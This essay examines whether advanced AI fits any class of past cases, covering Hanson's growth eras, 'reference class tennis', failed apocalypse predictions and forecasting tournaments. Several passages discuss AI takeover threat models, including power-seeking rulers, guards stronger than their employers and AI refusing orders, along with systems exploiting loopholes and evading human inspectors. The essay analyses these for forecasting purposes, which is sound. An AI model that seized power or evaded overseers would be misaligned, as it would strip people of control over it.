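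The history of human rulers is still useful for finding mechanisms to check for in AI systems. Revolutionaries with very different aims, including the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979, all tried to control the army, the police and the press. This fits Omohundro's argument that power helps with many goals. However, these revolutionaries were all human and had armed enemies, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether an AI system without human fears would do the same.

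Miller also warns against hiring a force stronger than its employer. His cases include the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and murdered several of them, and the Mamluks, slave soldiers who took over Egypt in 1250. Another of his examples could support a different conclusion. In 1802 Napoleon sent Polish troops to put down a rebellion by former slaves in what is now Haiti, and some of them deserted or changed sides. Napoleon lost soldiers he had counted on, but many people would say those soldiers were right. Anyone who wants AI systems to refuse unjust orders wants a similar kind of disobedience.

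The list of treacherous soldiers also leaves out the loyal ones. Most of the Pope's Swiss Guard died in 1527 while he escaped from an army sacking Rome, and Gurkhas from Nepal have fought for Britain for two centuries without trying to seize power there. Neither force was ever strong enough to rule the country that employed it. The Praetorians were the strongest force in Rome, and the main armies were on distant frontiers. In AD 193 they murdered an emperor and auctioned his throne to a senator, Didius Julianus. About two months later, Septimius Severus arrived from the Danube with his legions and disbanded the guard. If an AI system became as dangerous to its employers as the Praetorians were to theirs, the employers would need a stronger force that the system didn't control.

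## Is advanced AI too new for any class of past cases?

Forecasters have put advanced AI in very different classes of past cases. One class suggests that nothing remarkable will happen, and another that the world economy will soon double every few weeks.

In 2010 a commenter called taw on the website LessWrong chose "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" as the class of past cases. By taw's count, such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time. That would be a reason to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system uses each improvement to itself to make further ones and soon far surpasses humans.

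The economist Robin Hanson chose rare jumps in economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into three eras:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings in the era |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Unclear | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
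| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson reasoned that another jump of this size would make the world economy double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). He thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work, because human labour is the scarcest thing in a modern economy. He also thought a jump might already be overdue, based on the number of doublings in earlier eras. Ten years before, in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) had claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new era of growth within a century.

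Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, chose a third class of past cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Such general-purpose technologies changed a great deal, but only as fast as people and firms learned to use them. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

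Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones are harder to check for safety. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that courts and hospitals are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

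Both sides can cite adoption figures. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. But the AI users spent only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours on it, and a computer cost far more to try. Both sides are comparing how quickly AI and other technologies spread, so both accept past technologies as the class. The AI Futures Project departs from this comparison only when it predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will make past adoption rates irrelevant. Self-improvement would set AI apart from electricity, but computers have long helped engineers design better computers, so the difference is partly one of degree.

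### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered taw and Hanson in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He called their kind of exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's class of past cases with a different one. If he had to choose a class, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. From those cases he drew the lesson that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious.

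He complained that people could pick the right class only after they knew the outcome. If one AI system suddenly outgrew everything else, they would say it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the episode to a failed prophecy.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well in experiments. In one, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished those one day before the deadline too. Yudkowsky compared relying on that history to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

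He thought a reference class was usable only if the new case differed from the past cases no more than they differed from one another, and if similar forces were at work in all of them. He later wrote that someone who uses a class that fails this test is making an analogy.

Hanson's class is hard to test because it has only two cases, farming and industry. He considered adding two earlier jumps, one of them the appearance of animal brains, but called them very speculative. The two cases differ considerably, since farming spread over millennia and industry over centuries, but people did the thinking in both. In the jump Hanson predicts, machines would do it, so on that feature AI differs from the two cases more than they differ from each other.

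The record may not even contain separate jumps. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates from Bradford DeLong, an economic historian whom Hanson also relies on, but lists every doubling of world output since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the one after it was taking even longer. Hanson sees a switch from one steady rate to another in these centuries, but someone else could see a gradual acceleration that may resume, or one that ended around 1975.

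The class of hoped-for and feared new worlds has the opposite problem. It includes early Christians waiting for the Last Judgment and communists waiting for a classless society. These beliefs are so different that almost any bold prediction fits among them, so the class easily passes the first half of Yudkowsky's test but fails the second. Believers may share a longing for a better world or a fear of a worse one, which is a reason to distrust their confidence, but these feelings don't stop a machine from working.

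General-purpose technologies are the best class of past cases for advanced AI. The class has more cases than the others, the cases vary a good deal, and some of the same forces affect AI, such as regulation and firms' need to reorganise their work. The class seems a reasonable guide to how fast chatbots will spread through offices, but a much weaker one to a system that could run a research laboratory without people, because no earlier technology did anything comparable.

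Whether AI is too new therefore depends on the outcome someone wants to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Others had used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. That seems right, but it is a reason to doubt confident low estimates of the risk as well as high ones.

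Freitas-Groff found that estimates differed by outcome even within a single exercise. The average estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent, while those for the share of currently human-controlled resources that AI would come to control ranged from about 16 to 26 percent.

Yudkowsky's test is limited because it requires a measure of how different two cases are, and people who disagree about which class of past cases to use will usually disagree about that too. One reader pointed out that even this year's Christmas shopping is not a random draw from all the years of someone's life, so a forecaster still has to judge that it resembles the others. The test does help distinguish easy judgments of this kind from strained ones.

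Hanson denied that he was trying to end the argument with one projection. He thought inside and outside views lay on a continuum, and that the important thing was whether a forecaster's concepts had proved reliable. Yudkowsky wanted to set reference classes aside and reason from causes to "weak, vague predictions". Hanson replied that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were also summaries that left out detail, and asked how well people had predicted things with them before. That question is fair, because a forecaster who gives up on reference classes still has to show that their reasoning works.

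### Borrowed standing

Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, complained in 2021 that people had begun to use "outside view" for almost anything. He listed examples from hundreds of conversations. Some people meant a proper reference class with a data set. Others meant extending a trend, deferring to experts, or adjusting a guess because they suspected a bias. Some meant only that the idea sounded like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive was on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of things they called inside views.

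He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that outside views improve forecasts comes mainly from studies of such classes, so it gives little support to the other 80 percent. Someone who says "On the outside view, an AI takeover is unlikely" may sound as if they have counted past cases when they haven't.

Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the phrase "outside view" and name the method they were using. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because people would simply call the same weak comparisons "reference class forecasting". Another reader rarely found the phrase confusing and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to make clear that there are others. Whichever term the speaker uses, a listener can ask which cases the speaker counted and why.

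### People were once afraid of coffee

One popular argument uses a single past case. People once feared that coffee would do great harm, they were wrong, and so people who fear AI are wrong too. In 2024 Scott Alexander, answering a social media thread that made this argument, tried to find a version of it that worked:

- It might mean that most technologies turn out fine. But people argue in the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies.
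- It might mean that predictions of doom always fail. But plagues and wars have killed enormous numbers of people, and nobody predicted that coffee would end the world.
- It might show that a fear can be mistaken. That refutes only someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous.
- It might remind people of many false alarms. Then the speaker needs to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.
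- It might be one small piece of evidence among many. How much it adds depends on how the speaker found it.

The last version comes closest to working. If someone drew one alarm at random from a complete list and it proved false, we would learn a little about the list. But picking an alarm because it proved false is again selection on the outcome, with a sample of one, and shows only that at least one false alarm exists, which was already known.

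Alexander noticed that people on his own side do the same thing. They like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But this mistake about atomic energy doesn't show that experts are wrong about superintelligence.

The fear of coffee was also not foolish enough to support the argument. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed rebellion, and in 1675 Charles II of England tried to close them because his critics met there. Thirteen years later a revolution removed his brother from the throne. Coffee houses also served as meeting places before the French Revolution. It is hard to say how much difference they made, but the kings correctly predicted how people would use them.

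A blogger made this point more broadly in 2025. People had warned that machines would put textile workers out of work, that books would weaken memory, and that television would damage reading. The blogger thought all of these warnings had largely come true, although the benefits usually outweighed the harm. The claim about television is debatable, but skilled weavers certainly lost their livelihoods. Their case would be hard to score in a list of past alarms, because the weavers were right about their jobs but anyone who expected machines to make the whole country poorer was wrong.

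Epidemics show that one past case proves little. The swine flu alarm of 1976 proved false. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people responding to the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the rising curve of infections and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes so fast, even if they could not say what would stop the virus. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project cites the episode as a warning to people who dismiss AI risk as speculative. It admits that it could be accused of cherry-picking, and mentions the harmless return of Halley's comet in 1910 as a counterexample.

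### A run of failed apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europeans. By Landau-Taylor's figures, that was roughly the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

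Landau-Taylor finds that each case follows a similar course. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some then publish a vivid scenario set a decade or two ahead. Activists and journalists repeat the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the fear of AI is at an early stage of this course, and that those who promote it have not justified the step from "possible" to "soon".

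Counting Baldwin's bombers, that makes eight failed predictions, a small number for judging a rare disaster. If each prediction had a 10 percent chance of coming true and they were independent, all eight would fail about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Several are also closely related, so they amount to fewer than eight independent cases.

Some of these predictions have not really failed. The prediction that a large nuclear war would end civilisation is untested until someone fights one. Landau-Taylor points out that the models behind nuclear winter overestimated how long smoke from recent wildfires would stay in the stratosphere, which is better evidence against that prediction than the passing of time. Other predictions look false because people acted on the warning and removed the danger. Governments required factories to clean up their waste, and industry replaced the chemicals that were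 destroying the ozone layer.

The past cases also cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write such an essay, and probably few people would be left to write one after a complete collapse. Survivors will therefore always find that predictions of extinction have failed, whether the danger was large or small.

Landau-Taylor makes a narrower claim than taw did. He accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. His list is useful evidence of how readily people believe that technology is about to end the world. If they believe this readily, then widespread belief in an AI disaster is weak evidence that one is coming, and so is the prestige of the people who endorse the prediction. But the list can't show where a technical argument goes wrong.

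### Can the premise that AI is different be wrong?

So far the complaint has been about people who force AI into a class. *But AI is Different*, a short essay posted in 2026, makes the opposite complaint. Its author thinks that many arguments for extreme AI risk escape every precedent in the same way:

| Argument from experience | Reply that AI is different |
| --- | --- |
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so we can control AI | Slaves had human goals and limited power |
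| Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so AI need not either | A more intelligent system would find ways to do so |
| A shortage of computer chips limits how fast AI can improve itself | A superintelligent system would find a way round the shortage |

Each reply relies on a future system so capable that the comparison to past cases no longer holds. The essay objects that no observation could count against such a premise. Present systems can't refute it because they are not superintelligent, and the future system is described so vaguely that people can claim it differs from any past case in whatever way suits their argument. The author thinks this explains why well-informed people who know the same facts can put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

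The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives. It argues that if we can't agree on the causes of past events, we should trust armchair predictions about an unprecedented system even less.

A commenter who claimed to be an AI agent called Luci, and admitted having a stake in the matter, replied that the last point applies equally to people who say AI is relevantly like past cases. If causes are so hard to establish, nobody can be sure that AI belongs with coerced populations either. Luci concluded that the reasonable response would be wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when one of the possible outcomes is terrible. The first half of this reply is sound, but the second is incomplete, because caution has drawbacks too and wide uncertainty alone doesn't show how much caution is justified.

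Another reader thought that some questions have no useful historical data. Past technologies may show how fast firms will adopt AI. But the fact that electricity and television didn't automate all mental work tells us little about whether AI will, because it is much clearer how AI could do it. On whether humans will lose control of the future, this reader saw no alternative to reasoning about concepts and causes, while accepting that such reasoning often goes wrong. Barnett similarly demands that people argue directly about how AI systems work.

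A person can believe that AI is different and still say what would change their mind. They have to do it in advance and name a level of ability, or they can always answer that the system wasn't intelligent enough. Several observations would count against particular versions of the premise:

- AI systems do most of the research at AI companies for several years, but progress remains tied to the supply of chips. This would count against the idea that intelligence can get round any bottleneck.
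- Systems become much more capable, and they exploit loopholes in their instructions less often, including when they can't tell that anyone is testing them. This would count against the idea that intelligence leads to the single-minded pursuit of a goal.
- Weaker systems and human inspectors keep catching stronger systems that researchers have deliberately trained to evade them. This would count against the claim that past experience of control is irrelevant.

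None of these would settle the matter for a system far more capable than those tested. But if all three happened repeatedly as abilities grew, a believer would need a specific reason to expect the next system to be different.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a similar duty by making predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easier to check, because testing the one about persuasion requires someone to decide what a person's interests are.

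The AI Futures Project sees no reason why performance should be limited to the human level. It points out that an observer in 1980 might have thought no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but first gifted amateurs and then teams of them have since done so. This argument relies on past cases, so even people who call AI "profoundly abnormal" use precedent when a trend seems to support them.

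### How forecasts of AI have done

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
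| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds. Nobody can score these estimates yet, but the tournament's participants also forecast AI progress, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score.

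One surprise doesn't prove that a 2 percent forecast was unreasonable, but in 2026 the institute reported that recent results on tests of AI ability suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who expect next year to look like the last few will tend to underestimate change whenever it speeds up.

The tournament is limited evidence about base rates, because its forecasters may not have relied on them. Superforecasters often start from base rates, but Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation about what a superintelligent system might do. The low estimates of progress may have come from a poor choice of reference class, from intuition, or from not following the field closely.

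These errors also don't show which group was right about extinction. Anyone who gave a low figure because they thought AI would stay weak for most of the century now has a reason to raise it. But others may have expected people to keep control of very capable AI, and a gold medal in mathematics is no evidence against that. More capable systems could do more damage, but they could also help people find flaws in other systems.

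A good record on ordinary questions also can't show whom to trust about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet with the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. With another common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million.
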